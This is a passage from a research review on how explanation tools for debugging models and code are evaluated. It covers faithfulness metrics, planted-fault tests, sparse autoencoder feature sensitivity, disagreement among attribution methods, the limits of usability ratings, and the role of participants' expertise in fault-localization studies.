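
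Suppose a model marks a bug report as urgent with probability 0.90. The report contains the words "crash", "failure" and "production", and the model treats "crash" and "failure" as interchangeable. One explanation highlights "crash" and another highlights "production".

| Highlighted word | Probability with only this word | Loss (lower is better) | Probability without this word | Loss (higher is better) |
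|---|---|---|---|---|
| "crash" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| "production" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

"Crash" is the more faithful explanation by *sufficiency*, which measures how much of the prediction remains when the model sees only that word. But removing "crash" changes the prediction less than removing "production" does, because "failure" makes up for its absence, so "production" is more faithful by *comprehensiveness*, which measures the effect of removing a word.

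*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that such reversals can occur between these two measures, and between either of them and a third that checks how well the scores predict changes in the output. The paper argues that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open choices including which altered inputs to compare and what counts as a good result, and that researchers should justify these choices by the explanation's purpose. Comprehensiveness suits a developer who wants to know whether she can safely drop a requirement, because she needs to see what happens without it. Sufficiency would suit someone looking for the shortest prompt that still works.

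Deleting text to test an explanation causes further problems with language models. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model may still predict a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word is removed, and that removing a comma can change its answer. The output may stay the same because the model relied on what it learned in training, or change only because the altered prompt was unusual. Repeating the test with harmless changes, such as different punctuation, would show how much of the effect comes from altering the prompt at all.

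*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a test that is closer to how developers use explanations. An observer sees a model's answer, with or without the explanation, and predicts what the model will do with a slightly different input. A faithful explanation should make the predictions more accurate. The observer doesn't have to be a person, so researchers could run this test too before recruiting anyone.

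### Planting a fault in the model

Researchers can also train a model to depend on a chosen cue, then check whether explanations reveal it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) did this with image classifiers and 15 attribution methods, which produce heatmaps of the pixels. They placed every bird in the training pictures against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The classifier then told skies from forests with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds.

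They planted three other faults as well, and compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1.

| Planted fault | What the heatmaps showed |
|---|---|
| The background gives away the label | Most methods highlighted the background |
| A tenth of the training labels are wrong | A mislabelled picture had much the same heatmap as when its label was right (similarity 0.73 to 0.99) |
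| Random values replace the weights of the upper layers | Some methods, including Guided Backpropagation, produced much the same heatmap as before |
| The model receives a kind of picture it was not trained on | In some settings the heatmaps looked normal, although the ranking of the pixels was almost unrelated |

The background results are good but vary by method. Compared with an ideal heatmap that puts all its weight on the background, 13 of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a more lenient standard.

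Replacing the weights takes especially little compute because it needs no new training. If a heatmap stays the same when the upper layers hold random numbers, it contains no information about what those layers learned. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses this case to argue that a check is worthless unless it can refute the explanation.

The background test was artificially easy because the researchers knew where to look. In a follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) considered an engineer who receives a faulty model without knowing what is wrong with it. They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, with a hospital's tag on every X-ray from the youngest group. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the tag to other X-rays made the model reassign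 more than 85% of them to that group.

When the tag was in the picture, four methods produced heatmaps for faulty models that resembled the ideal one moderately or well, with scores from 0.65 to 0.81. But the heatmaps for models that ignored the tag also scored between 0.46 and 0.61. On pictures of dogs, the simplest method's heatmaps were slightly closer to highlighting only the tag when the model ignored it (0.76) than when the model relied on it (0.71). An engineer would therefore have learned very little from seeing the tag highlighted. None of the methods reliably revealed a blurred background, even to someone who knew about the blur.

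An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at pictures without one. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the heatmaps would not alert her, but their figures don't clearly support this. For three of the four methods, heatmaps from faulty and normal models had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the paper's own rule of thumb. The heatmaps did differ, although they could not point to a tag that wasn't in the picture.

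Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested whether such differences contain usable information. For each planted cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of model had produced it, and tested it on explanations from models it had not seen. With heatmaps, its accuracy was 80% for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was higher, at 84% to 90%, on pictures from the affected class with the cue removed.

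They also found a weakness in the similarity scores. In a test with made-up explanations, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the 2022 measure for known cues, while perfect heatmaps scored 1.000. Their own classifier separated the two easily, with 51% for noise and 82% for perfect heatmaps.

So the heatmaps contained evidence of the hidden fault, but people often could not see it. The classifier had also learned from 140 models whose condition was known, but an engineer normally has one model and no such training. Like the theoretic value, the classifier's accuracy shows what an explanation could offer, but people may achieve much less.

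More recent work warns against inferring faithfulness from other good qualities, such as robustness. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested methods that use explanations during training to steer models away from shortcuts. One method could make a model more robust to the shortcut while making its explanations less faithful.

### Checking internal features

Explanations built on a sparse autoencoder need a different check, because developers see a name such as "harmful request" and assume that the feature is active whenever the name applies. The examples behind the name cannot show which passages the feature missed. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measure how often a feature responds when it should:

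1. They collect 15 passages on which the feature is active.
2. A language model reads these and writes 10 new passages like them.
3. The feature's *sensitivity* is the share of new passages on which it is active.

The language model works from the examples, not the feature's name, so a badly chosen name can't lower the score. A tool that displays names should also pass a version of the test in which the new passages are based on the name, since the name is all a developer has.

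Most features did well, but some that looked easy to interpret did not. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. These failures were not due to flaws in the new passages. In a blind comparison, human judges found 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of other real examples.

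These figures probably make the SAE look better than it is. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 of its features and could test only 2,061, because the rest were active too rarely or did not respond even to shortened versions of their own examples. They also found that average sensitivity falls as SAEs get larger.

Low sensitivity matters most when a developer takes an inactive feature as evidence that a request is safe. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 requests are harmful, and a "harmful request" feature is never active on the other 900. With a sensitivity of 0.2, the feature is inactive on 980 requests, 80 of which are harmful. The probability that a request is harmful when the feature is inactive is therefore about 8%, only slightly below the overall rate of 10%. With a sensitivity of 0.95, it would be about 0.6%.

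The published benchmarks that researchers may use to choose an SAE for a study are less dependable than they look. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the metrics in SAEBench, the standard collection, by repeating each evaluation with different random seeds, following SAEs through training, and building artificial data in which the true features were known.

Two metrics failed badly, including Spurious Correlation Removal, the one that most resembles debugging. It starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers switch off the SAE features linked to gender. With 500 features switched off, the score fell as the SAE trained, as if an untrained SAE were better. Targeted Probe Perturbation, which measures whether switching off features damages one concept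 without harming others, had the same problem. With 50 features switched off, its average score was 0.094, and two SAEs had to differ by 0.083 before a single run of each could separate them reliably.

The most reliable metric, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets to measure how well a few features identify a concept. A score difference of only 0.008 was enough to tell two SAEs apart. But when Chanin compared four variants of one design, only seven of 34 metrics could distinguish them with confidence, and four of those seven measured how closely the SAE copies the model's activity. A small lead on a benchmark is therefore a poor reason to pick one SAE over a similar one.

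A good benchmark score describes the SAE as a whole. To find out whether a feature shown to a developer contributed to a particular output, researchers have to switch that feature off and see whether the output changes.

### When methods disagree

Different attribution methods often explain the same prediction differently. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered such disagreements. The interviewees cared mainly about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each pushed the prediction up or down.

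The measures that Krishna and colleagues built from these answers can give very different results for the same pair of explanations. Suppose one method explains a bug prediction by lines changed, number of authors and file age, in that order, and another puts the number of authors first and lines changed second. They agree on all three features but on only one of the three positions. For a model that classified news articles, most pairs of methods agreed on fewer than a tenth of the positions among the top 11 words. For images, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions, while two methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

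Attribution methods still disagree. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk models, SHAP and LIME share eight of their ten most important features, but the feature LIME ranks first is eleventh in SHAP's ranking. A user study of one method is therefore weak evidence about attribution in general.

Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement is informative only if both methods are meant to calculate the same quantity, with the same reference point and the same way of altering inputs. They recommend first checking that both explain the same output and divide the input into the same parts. They also cite a proof that no attribution method can satisfy all of a short list of intuitive requirements, so some disagreement would remain even if every method worked as intended. Agreement does not prove that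 the explanations are faithful to the model, because two methods built in similar ways may share the same errors.

Practitioners have had little basis for choosing between explanations. When Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

Another response is to merge the explanations. In *XMENTOR*, Roy, Roy and colleagues (2026) found that LIME, SHAP and BreakDown disagreed about software defect predictions, mostly over the order of the features. Their tool combines the three by a form of voting, and nearly 90% of participants preferred the combined view. But voting produces a consistent result whether or not it is right. In the paper's worked example, the final list of five important features includes one to which two of the three methods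 assigned no effect. The merged list therefore needs the same tests as any other explanation.

### Whether an explanation has to be faithful to be useful

Some researchers think this concern with faithfulness is misplaced. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a language model's account of its own answer can help people act even if its faithfulness is in doubt, provided they treat it as an argument to evaluate. A doctor can weigh the evidence for a diagnosis without knowing whether the model relied on it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) similarly distinguishes between a medical practitioner, who needs a faithful explanation for a diagnosis, and a student, who may learn more from a plausible one. As the vowel example showed, faithfulness alone does not make an explanation useful.

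Yet Herrewijnen and colleagues also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The two positions are compatible if we separate what a developer learns from an explanation about her problem from what she learns about the model. If a misleading highlight prompts her to run her vowel function on "sky" and she finds a bug, the test result is valid no matter why she ran the test. In this case the critics are right, and the number of bugs found matters more than the tool's faithfulness.

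They are wrong when the developer has to rely on the explanation itself. If she removes message headers from the training data because a tool indicated that the model relied on them, but the model was actually using people's names, she has retrained it for nothing. An auditor who approves a model because a heatmap wrongly shows no reliance on a hospital tag is in a worse position, because nothing later will expose the mistake.

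Many uses fall between these cases. A developer may check every requirement that a tool marks as suspicious and skip the rest. Her checks protect her from the tool's errors on the marked requirements, but she relies on the tool being right about the ones she skips. A team could still run a user study of a tool that failed the tests above, provided it claims only that the highlights led people to more faults in that setting. If the explanations aren't faithful to the model, the team has little reason to expect the same benefit when the model changes.

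## What usability scores and ratings of usefulness can show

Most teams that study an explanation tool with practitioners ask them what they think of it. The questions take little effort to ask, and a team can have answers within days. The answers can show whether people can operate the tool, how hard the work feels and whether they like it. Makers of these tools often go further and treat favourable answers as evidence that the tools improve decisions.

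### Five common instruments

| Instrument | What participants do | What it measures well |
|---|---|---|
| System Usability Scale (SUS) | Rate ten fixed statements about a tool from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) | Whether people find the tool easy to operate |
| NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) | Rate a task they have just done on six scales, including mental demand, effort and frustration | How hard the work felt |
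| Likert ratings | Rate statements that the researchers wrote for the study, usually from 1 to 5 | Opinions about a particular part of the tool |
| Preference questions | Choose between versions | Which version people would rather have |
| Think-aloud interviews | Say what they are thinking as they work | Where people get stuck or misread the display |

The odd-numbered SUS statements are favourable ("I thought the system was easy to use") and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable. Researchers subtract 1 from each odd answer, subtract each even answer from 5, add up the ten results and multiply by 2.5. With *r*<sub>i</sub> as the answer to statement *i*, the score is

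$$\text{SUS} = 2.5\,\Bigl[\sum_{i\ \text{odd}}(r_i-1)+\sum_{i\ \text{even}}(5-r_i)\Bigr]$$

A developer who answers 4 on every odd item and 2 on every even item gets 3 points for each, or 30 in total, which is multiplied by 2.5 to give a score of 75. Someone who answers 4 to everything out of politeness scores only 50, because the alternating statements cancel out a habit of agreeing. The scale runs from 0 to 100, but the score isn't a percentage. The usual benchmark for an average product is 68, so 75 is a little better than average.

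None of the ten statements in the System Usability Scale is about whether the tool's output is true. NASA-TLX has a different limitation because the workload it measures can fall for good or bad reasons. A developer's effort drops if the tool does some of her work, but also if she stops checking the parts of the prompt that the tool did not highlight strongly. A useful warning might even increase her workload if she runs a test because of it.

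These instruments work best for finding faults in the interface, and a handful of users can be enough. Suppose a confusing legend leads one user in three to think that dark green means "correct". The chance that at least one of five users makes this mistake is 1 − (2/3)<sup>5</sup>, or 87%. A problem that affects one user in twenty would turn up in only 23% of such groups. Five users can therefore expose most of the serious interface faults, provided the researchers watch them work. So small a group can't show whether the tool improves decisions, because that requires estimating how often people are right with and without it.

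### The FeatureSHAP survey

Vitale and colleagues write in their abstract that FeatureSHAP helps practitioners "make more informed decisions". Their evidence is a survey of 37 people from their academic network. Eighteen (48.6%) were PhD students, eight (21.6%) were master's students and seven (18.9%) worked in industry, although they describe the whole group as professionals.

Each participant saw the same six examples: three pieces of code that GPT-4.1-nano had written from a prompt, and three summaries it had written of existing code. FeatureSHAP had highlighted the input in every example. Participants then answered four questions on a scale from 1 to 5:

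- Were the darkest parts also the most important ones behind the output?
- How far did the highlighting help them understand the output?
- Did it help them determine whether the output matched the input?
- Would it assist them in accepting, modifying or rejecting the output?

The median rating was 4 for both faithfulness (the first question) and usefulness (the other three), and most answers fell between 3 and 5. The weakest result was a median of 3 for faithfulness on the second code-writing example.

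Only the last survey question concerns a decision, and it is hypothetical, so respondents did not actually accept, modify or reject anything. The researchers did not score whether the six outputs were correct because they wanted opinions of the explanations.

The survey also had no control condition, so the median of 4 can't be compared with ratings of the same examples with random highlighting or none. That comparison matters because participants could often judge the output without help. In one example, the input is a function called `create_instance`, and the model's summary begins by describing the creation of a new compute instance. FeatureSHAP gives the line with the function's name 45.53% of the credit. Most programmers would notice the match between the name and the summary unaided, and would then struggle to say how much the highlighting had contributed.

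The written comments are more informative than the ratings. One participant worried about code that did the highlighted things well and ignored the rest, writing, "I might mistakenly accept generated code." Vitale and colleagues reply that explanations support developers' judgement and that developers still have to check the code. That is sensible advice, but the survey provides no evidence on whether developers would follow it.

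Several others wrote that the highlighting helps users understand "whether the model tackled all the requirements in the prompt". The paper counts this as praise, but they misunderstood the tool. As the vowel example showed, the code can fail a requirement with dark highlighting and satisfy one with pale highlighting. People who think the shading shows whether a requirement was met will rate the tool highly for something it can't do.

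Vitale and colleagues released the paper as a preprint in 2025, and a journal published a longer version in August 2026. The longer version adds a test of how consistently the tool splits prompts into parts, a comparison with a method that scores single tokens, and measurements of running time and cost. The survey participants and ratings are unchanged, and Vitale and colleagues still claim more informed decisions in the abstract. In one passage of the discussion, they now write more carefully that participants "reported improved understanding and decision support", which the survey can support. As in the preprint, they acknowledge that their assessments rely on practitioners' perceptions.

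### Ratings of explanations for defect predictions

Software engineering researchers have collected similar ratings for defect prediction models, which estimate how likely a file or change is to contain a bug. Jiarpakdee, Tantithamthavorn and Grundy, in *Practitioners’ Perceptions of the Goals and Visual Explanations of Defect Prediction Models* (2021), asked 50 practitioners about three uses of these models: finding risky files, learning what has been associated with past defects, and explaining why the model flagged a particular file. For each use, 82% to 84% of them considered it worthwhile, and 74% to 78% said they were willing to adopt the models.

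The respondents also rated eight techniques by the charts they produce. For explaining a prediction about one file, they liked LIME best, with 66% to 78% rating it favourably for usefulness, insight and quality. One respondent found LIME's chart easy to understand but said they would be "too tired to read 10 charts for 10 files". The same person described the short if-then rules of another technique, Anchor, as "Exactly what I need". A developer may have dozens of files to check before a release, so the complaint about reading many charts could matter more to a designer than LIME's lead in the ratings.

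LIME's popularity is not evidence that its explanations are accurate. When Roy and colleagues compared explanations of defect predictions from LIME, SHAP and BreakDown, LIME's explanations differed from the other two tools' more than those differed from each other.

The nearly 90% preference for XMENTOR, Roy and colleagues' tool for merging the three explanations, comes from a study of 42 practitioners. Of these, 37 installed the tool in a code editor and used it, and 33 of the 37 would definitely recommend it. Every participant agreed that it was useful for making decisions. Because the 37 had used the tool, their answers about operating it are good evidence. For example, 27% reported installation problems, most of which the developers could presumably fix.

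The preference for merged explanations is weaker evidence because participants knew which answer the researchers were hoping for by the time they stated a preference. They had first read how the merging algorithm handles disagreements. They had then looked at examples of conflicting explanations, said which kind of conflict was most severe, and answered whether merging reduced the disagreement.

Roy and colleagues did not run a blind comparison, in which participants would see a merged list and a list from SHAP alone without knowing which was which. The closest they came was having GPT-5 rate explanations from 1 to 5. The merged lists scored higher than SHAP's for relevance (3.68 to 3.65) and completeness (3.28 to 3.15) but lower for clarity (3.75 to 3.81). A language model's ratings can't replace practitioners' opinions, but these gaps are tiny compared with a 90% preference. The researchers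 acknowledge that they tested the merging through practitioners' perceptions and did not measure the accuracy of decisions.

In *Explaining Software Fault Predictions to Spreadsheet Users*, Mukhtar, Hofer and colleagues (2023) measured understanding as well as opinions. They gave 120 people a spreadsheet in which a debugging tool had highlighted three faulty formulas. A control group saw only a score for how suspicious each formula was, while the other groups each saw one form of explanation. Participants described in their own words why each formula might be wrong, and human judges assessed their answers. Participants filled in a questionnaire about the tool only after writing their descriptions.

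Well-designed explanations in plain language improved both participants' understanding of the faults and their trust in the tool. The result on understanding is much stronger evidence than a rating would be, because participants had to demonstrate what they understood. The increase in trust is hard to interpret. Every highlighted formula was faulty, so trusting the tool more did them no harm. If some highlights had been false alarms, the same increase in trust might have led people to change formulas that were correct.

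### How ratings go wrong

Participants often want to please the researcher. The FeatureSHAP survey drew on its authors' academic network, and 22 of XMENTOR's 42 participants came through professional contacts and their referrals. A doctoral student rating a colleague's tool has a reason to score it highly regardless of its quality. Collecting answers anonymously and hiding which of several tools the researchers built help reduce this bias.

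Explanations that are easy to read, which psychologists call *fluent*, also tend to feel correct. This tendency is a particular problem for a tool like XMENTOR, because one list would probably feel clearer than three even if it put the wrong feature first.

A new tool may also get more attention and goodwill in its first session than it would later. The whole XMENTOR study took participants an estimated 25 to 30 minutes, including the time before they installed anything. Their enthusiasm, even if sincere, may be a poor guide to what they would think after reading the tool's output every day for a month.

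Hypothetical questions add another difficulty because participants have to predict their own behaviour. Someone asked whether highlighting would help her review code may picture herself studying it carefully, when she might only glance at it with a deadline approaching.

Even experienced developers can be wrong about their own field. In *Assessing Developer Beliefs*, Shrikanth and Menzies (2019) compared developers' beliefs about software defects, taken from an earlier survey, with data from real projects. They found several notable discrepancies and concluded that documenting such beliefs "should be the start, not the end" of research.

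Politeness, fluency and novelty mostly raise ratings, so a high median means little on its own. A difference between the ratings of two explanations in the same study is more informative, since some of the same biases raise both. But the explanation people prefer may not be the one that helps them most.

### A preference that changed with the task

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether ratings predict performance. They showed online workers pictures of 24 plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of each plate's nutrients, and was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four plates it considered similar or listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

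In the first experiment, 183 people saw the explanation and predicted what the AI would decide. Predicting the AI's decision is a *proxy task*, an easier substitute for the decision researchers care about. In the second experiment, participants made the decision about fat themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's recommendations and both kinds of explanation.

| | Similar plates | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
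| **Predicting the AI's decision** | | |
| Would prefer this AI for judging fat content | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Making the decision themselves** | | |
| Preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People in the first experiment, who only predicted the AI's decisions, expected to prefer explanations that showed similar plates. People who did the real task preferred explanations that listed ingredients. They also trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, but they caught more of its errors when it showed similar plates.

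Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from effort. Participants in the first experiment found the ingredients more mentally demanding, and they couldn't do the task without studying them. In the real task, participants could just accept the recommendation, and a list of ingredients may have made the AI look competent even to people who didn't check the list.

The preference for ingredients affected accuracy less than the last row of the table suggests. The AI was usually right, so overall accuracy was similar, at about 74% with similar plates and 73% with ingredients, and the difference was not statistically significant. If the small advantage of ingredients when the AI was right is real, which the experiment couldn't establish, ingredients would give higher overall accuracy with any AI that was right more than about 83% of the time. A team that mainly fears missed errors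 would still do better with similar plates.

Ratings agreed with performance on the broader comparison between seeing explanations and seeing only the AI's recommendations. Participants who saw explanations found the AI more helpful (3.78 against 3.26 out of 5) and were right more often (74% against 68%). Someone relying only on the ratings would have correctly decided whether to include explanations but misjudged which kind exposed more errors.

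Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with an almost identical set-up and got the same main results, so the reversal is unlikely to be a fluke. But both rounds used the same kind of food task, and neither shows how often preferences would mislead a team choosing a debugging tool. The paper also cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when misleading explanations concealed the bias as when truthful ones revealed it.

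Asking people to think aloud can change the result too. In a third study, 11 people described their reasoning while doing the real task, and eight of them preferred similar plates. If the true share were 37%, as in the silent version, eight or more people in a group of 11 would have this preference only about 2% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made participants study the explanations more closely, as the proxy task had. This is plausible, but the 11 were mostly graduate students, who may have differed from online workers in other ways.

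Many of the 11 participants said similar plates made errors easier to spot, yet they accepted more wrong recommendations with them. Think-aloud sessions are therefore useful for learning how people read an explanation, but researchers should measure preferences and accuracy while participants work as they normally would.

### What ratings are still good for

The best argument for asking developers what they like is that most of them can ignore a tool they don't want. Suppose one tool raises the share of correct decisions by 10 percentage points among the people who use it, but only 5% of the team does. Another raises it by 3 points, and 60% of the team uses it. If everyone makes the same number of decisions, the first tool raises the whole team's share of correct decisions by 0.5 points and the second by 1.8. A researcher who measured only the effect on users would choose the first tool,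 even though the second helps the team more.

But popularity also increases the harm a flawed tool does. If the second tool lowered its users' accuracy by 3 points, the team's overall accuracy would fall by 1.8 points, and an unpopular tool with the same flaw would do far less damage. Poor ratings can therefore be a good reason to redesign a tool before paying for an experiment, but a tool with good ratings still needs the experiment. Counting how often developers still open the tool after several weeks would also be a better guide to adoption than their stated enthusiasm, which is only a rough one.

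The other argument is speed. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that experiments with realistic tasks are expensive and may slow innovation. A team with ten possible layouts can't run an experiment for each, but it could soon learn from a few think-aloud sessions which layouts people misread. The method can't prove that a good design works, but that matters less at this stage because the aim is to discard bad ones.

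Later on, ratings are most useful alongside a measure of performance, as Buçinca and colleagues recommend. For example, if participants report little effort and high confidence but make more mistakes, an even easier display could lead to further mistakes.

The FeatureSHAP survey could have provided such a comparison with a modest change. Participants could have accepted, modified or rejected each of the six outputs before rating the highlighting. The researchers could then have used the correct answers to check whether the people who found the highlighting most helpful also made the right decisions.

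## Choosing participants and measuring their familiarity with debugging

An explanation may help only some developers. Suppose highlighting lets experienced developers fix a fifth more bugs but doesn't help beginners. A team that recruits only beginners will find no benefit, while a team that recruits only experienced developers will find a large one, and both results will be accurate for the people tested. Researchers therefore need to decide which developers they want to help, and then recruit participants who know about as much as those developers do.

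Job titles and years of experience are weak evidence of what someone knows about debugging. *Theory of Troubleshooting* (2026) cites research showing that developers have little or no education in debugging, so two people with the same title may have picked up very different skills at work.

### Four kinds of prior knowledge

Studies often record a single figure for "experience", but at least four kinds of knowledge can change how much an explanation helps.

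| Knowledge of | How it could raise the benefit | How it could lower the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging programs | She can turn a suspicious line into a diagnosis and a repair | She would have found the line quickly anyway |
| Debugging trained models | She recognises a word from a message header as a cue the model should not use | She would have checked the headers without a prompt |
| The explanation method | She knows that a pale requirement may be redundant | She expects the method to fail and ignores a correct warning |
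| The application domain | She sees at once that a hospital's tag cannot affect the age of a bone | She already knows which inputs matter |

The knowledge that helps developers use an explanation also helps them debug without one, so explanations may most benefit those with moderate knowledge, who can act on a hint but still need it. *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice* (2026), which followed developers through 17 debugging tasks, found that they use past experience to skip some information gathering. A tool that gathers the same information would save them little work.

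Participants may have one kind of knowledge but lack another. In *Using an LLM to Help With Code Understanding*, Nam, Macvean and colleagues (2024) gave 32 people an assistant built on GPT-3.5 and asked them to modify code that used unfamiliar Python libraries. Those with more experience in the subject, such as 3D rendering, scored higher on a quiz about the code, but general programming experience had no clear effect on the score.

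### A ranked list that helped some students

Parnin and Orso recruited students from graduate courses that had taught them debugging, including automated fault localization. Some had programmed little outside university, while others had run their own companies. The students probably knew more than most developers about how the tool worked.

The tool, Tarantula, gives a high score to statements that run mainly when the program fails. The usual formula for a statement *s* is

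$$\text{suspiciousness}(s)=\frac{f(s)/F}{f(s)/F+p(s)/P}$$

where *f*(*s*) of the *F* failing runs and *p*(*s*) of the *P* passing runs execute the statement. For Tetris, the researchers recorded ten games, and only the two in which the player rotated a square block ran the faulty statement. A statement that ran in those two games and no others scores 1, while one that ran in all ten scores 0.5. Participants saw the ranked statements as a list in their code editor and could click on one to open it.

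In the main experiment, 24 students had up to 30 minutes for each of two faults. The easier one made a square Tetris block rise when the player rotated it. The harder one made NanoXML, a library for reading XML files, report mismatched tags in a file whose tags matched. One group used the list for Tetris and only an ordinary debugger for NanoXML, and the other group did the reverse. Eighteen students completed the Tetris task and ten completed the NanoXML task.

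| Average time to finish (minutes:seconds) | With the list | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris, everyone who finished it | 12:42 | 14:14 |
| Tetris, the ten people who finished both tasks | 8:51 | 14:28 |
| NanoXML, the same ten people | 20:16 | 22:30 |

Only the difference in the second row is statistically significant, and Parnin and Orso used it to conclude that the tool helped experts with the easy task. Nobody debugged the same program both with and without the tool, so the last two rows compare different halves of the ten.

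The study did not measure expertise before the experiment. It classed participants as experts if they finished both tasks, and the tool may have influenced who finished. The group that debugged Tetris unaided had the tool's list for NanoXML. If the list helped a few weaker debuggers finish NanoXML, they were counted as experts, and their slow unaided times on Tetris made the list look more helpful on that task. The experts in this group took 14:28 on Tetris, slightly longer than the average for everyone in the group who finished it. Experts should have been faster, so this hints that the list did affect who counted as an expert, though with so few people it could also be chance. A short test of expertise before the experiment would have avoided the problem, because the tool could not have affected the scores.

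Logs of participants' clicks show that they used the list of statements in different ways. In 37% of moves they jumped by more than one position, and on average they changed direction about ten times. Many were looking for a statement that fitted a guess they had already made. This was easier in Tetris, where they could scan for words such as "rotation". But the people who finished neither task almost always went through the list one statement at a time. Even finding the right line was often not enough, since nine of the ten people who clicked on the faulty statement went on using the tool, for another ten minutes on average.

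Completion times also did not reflect a possible benefit of the list. Several people without the list changed the rotation code so that the block stopped rising, but left the underlying fault in place. Nobody who used the list to fix Tetris did this.

### Why later experiments disagreed

*Revisiting the Practical Use of Automated Software Fault Localization Techniques* (Ang, Perez and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the work that followed. Gouveia and colleagues had tested a tool that displays suspicious code as diagrams, and Xie and colleagues had repeated the comparison with many more students. *“Automated Debugging Considered Harmful” Considered Harmful* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2016) used professionals and real bugs.

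| Experiment | Participants | Faults | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gouveia and colleagues | 40 people | One planted fault | Tool users found it about 9 minutes sooner |
| Xie and colleagues | 207 students | 17 tasks in programs of 17 to 500 lines | No time saved, and a poor ranking could cost time |
| Xia and colleagues | 36 professionals | 16 real bugs in projects of 22,000 to 96,000 lines | Fixes took 11 or 16 minutes with a list and 26 without |

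Xia and colleagues recruited developers with three to four years of experience from two outsourcing companies and gave each of them four bugs to fix. They made up the rankings of likely fault locations instead of running a real tool. One group saw the fault in the top five, another saw it between sixth and tenth, and a third had no list. The groups fixed 98%, 94% and 77% of their bugs, respectively. The average times leave out the bugs that people failed to fix, so they probably understate the benefit of the lists. For one bug, caused by a division that lost its fractional part, all three developers with the most accurate list found a fix within 17 minutes, and all three without a list failed.

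We can't conclude from these experiments that professionals benefit more than students, because the experiments differ in too many other ways, including the quality of the ranking. Parnin and Orso's tool ranked the Tetris fault seventh and the NanoXML fault 83rd. To test whether rank mattered, they gave ten more students the list and, for half of them, moved the Tetris fault to 35th and the NanoXML fault to 16th. Neither change had a significant effect on speed, but with five people in each group, only a huge effect could have been significant. Xia and colleagues add that a move from 83rd to 16th may not matter if people stop trusting a list after the first few lines. In their own study, 18 of the 24 people with a list checked the first five statements in order, but only eight went on to the sixth.

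The studies also differed in how much code participants had to search and what clues they had about the bug. Xie and colleagues' largest program had 500 lines, which a student can read in full. Parnin and Orso described each failure in words or with an error message. Xia and colleagues supplied only tests, at least one of which failed. One of their developers said he would not have known where to begin without the list.

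The professionals' results therefore show how much a good ranking can help in a large, unfamiliar project. They don't show that professional experience made the difference, because testing that would require giving students and professionals the same bugs and the same lists. They also provide little evidence about a real tool that sometimes leaves the fault out of its top ten, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a tool whose accuracy varies.

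### Familiarity with models and explanations

Someone can work with machine learning every day and know little about explanation tools. The ten practitioners studied in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) rated the role of machine learning in their jobs at 6.7 out of 7 on average, but their experience with explanation tools at only 3.2.

The tool in this study showed the *weight of evidence*, which compares how likely a piece of evidence is under two hypotheses. It is the last term in this form of Bayes' rule:

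$$\log\frac{P(h\mid e)}{P(h'\mid e)}=\log\frac{P(h)}{P(h')}+\log\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid h')}$$

Here *e* is the evidence, *h* is the class the model predicted and *h′* is the alternative. Suppose one patient in ten has flu, and a fever is twice as common among patients with flu as among the others. A fever doubles the odds of flu from 1:9 to 2:9, so the probability rises from 10% to only 18%. A user who looks at the evidence but forgets the starting odds will be far too confident.

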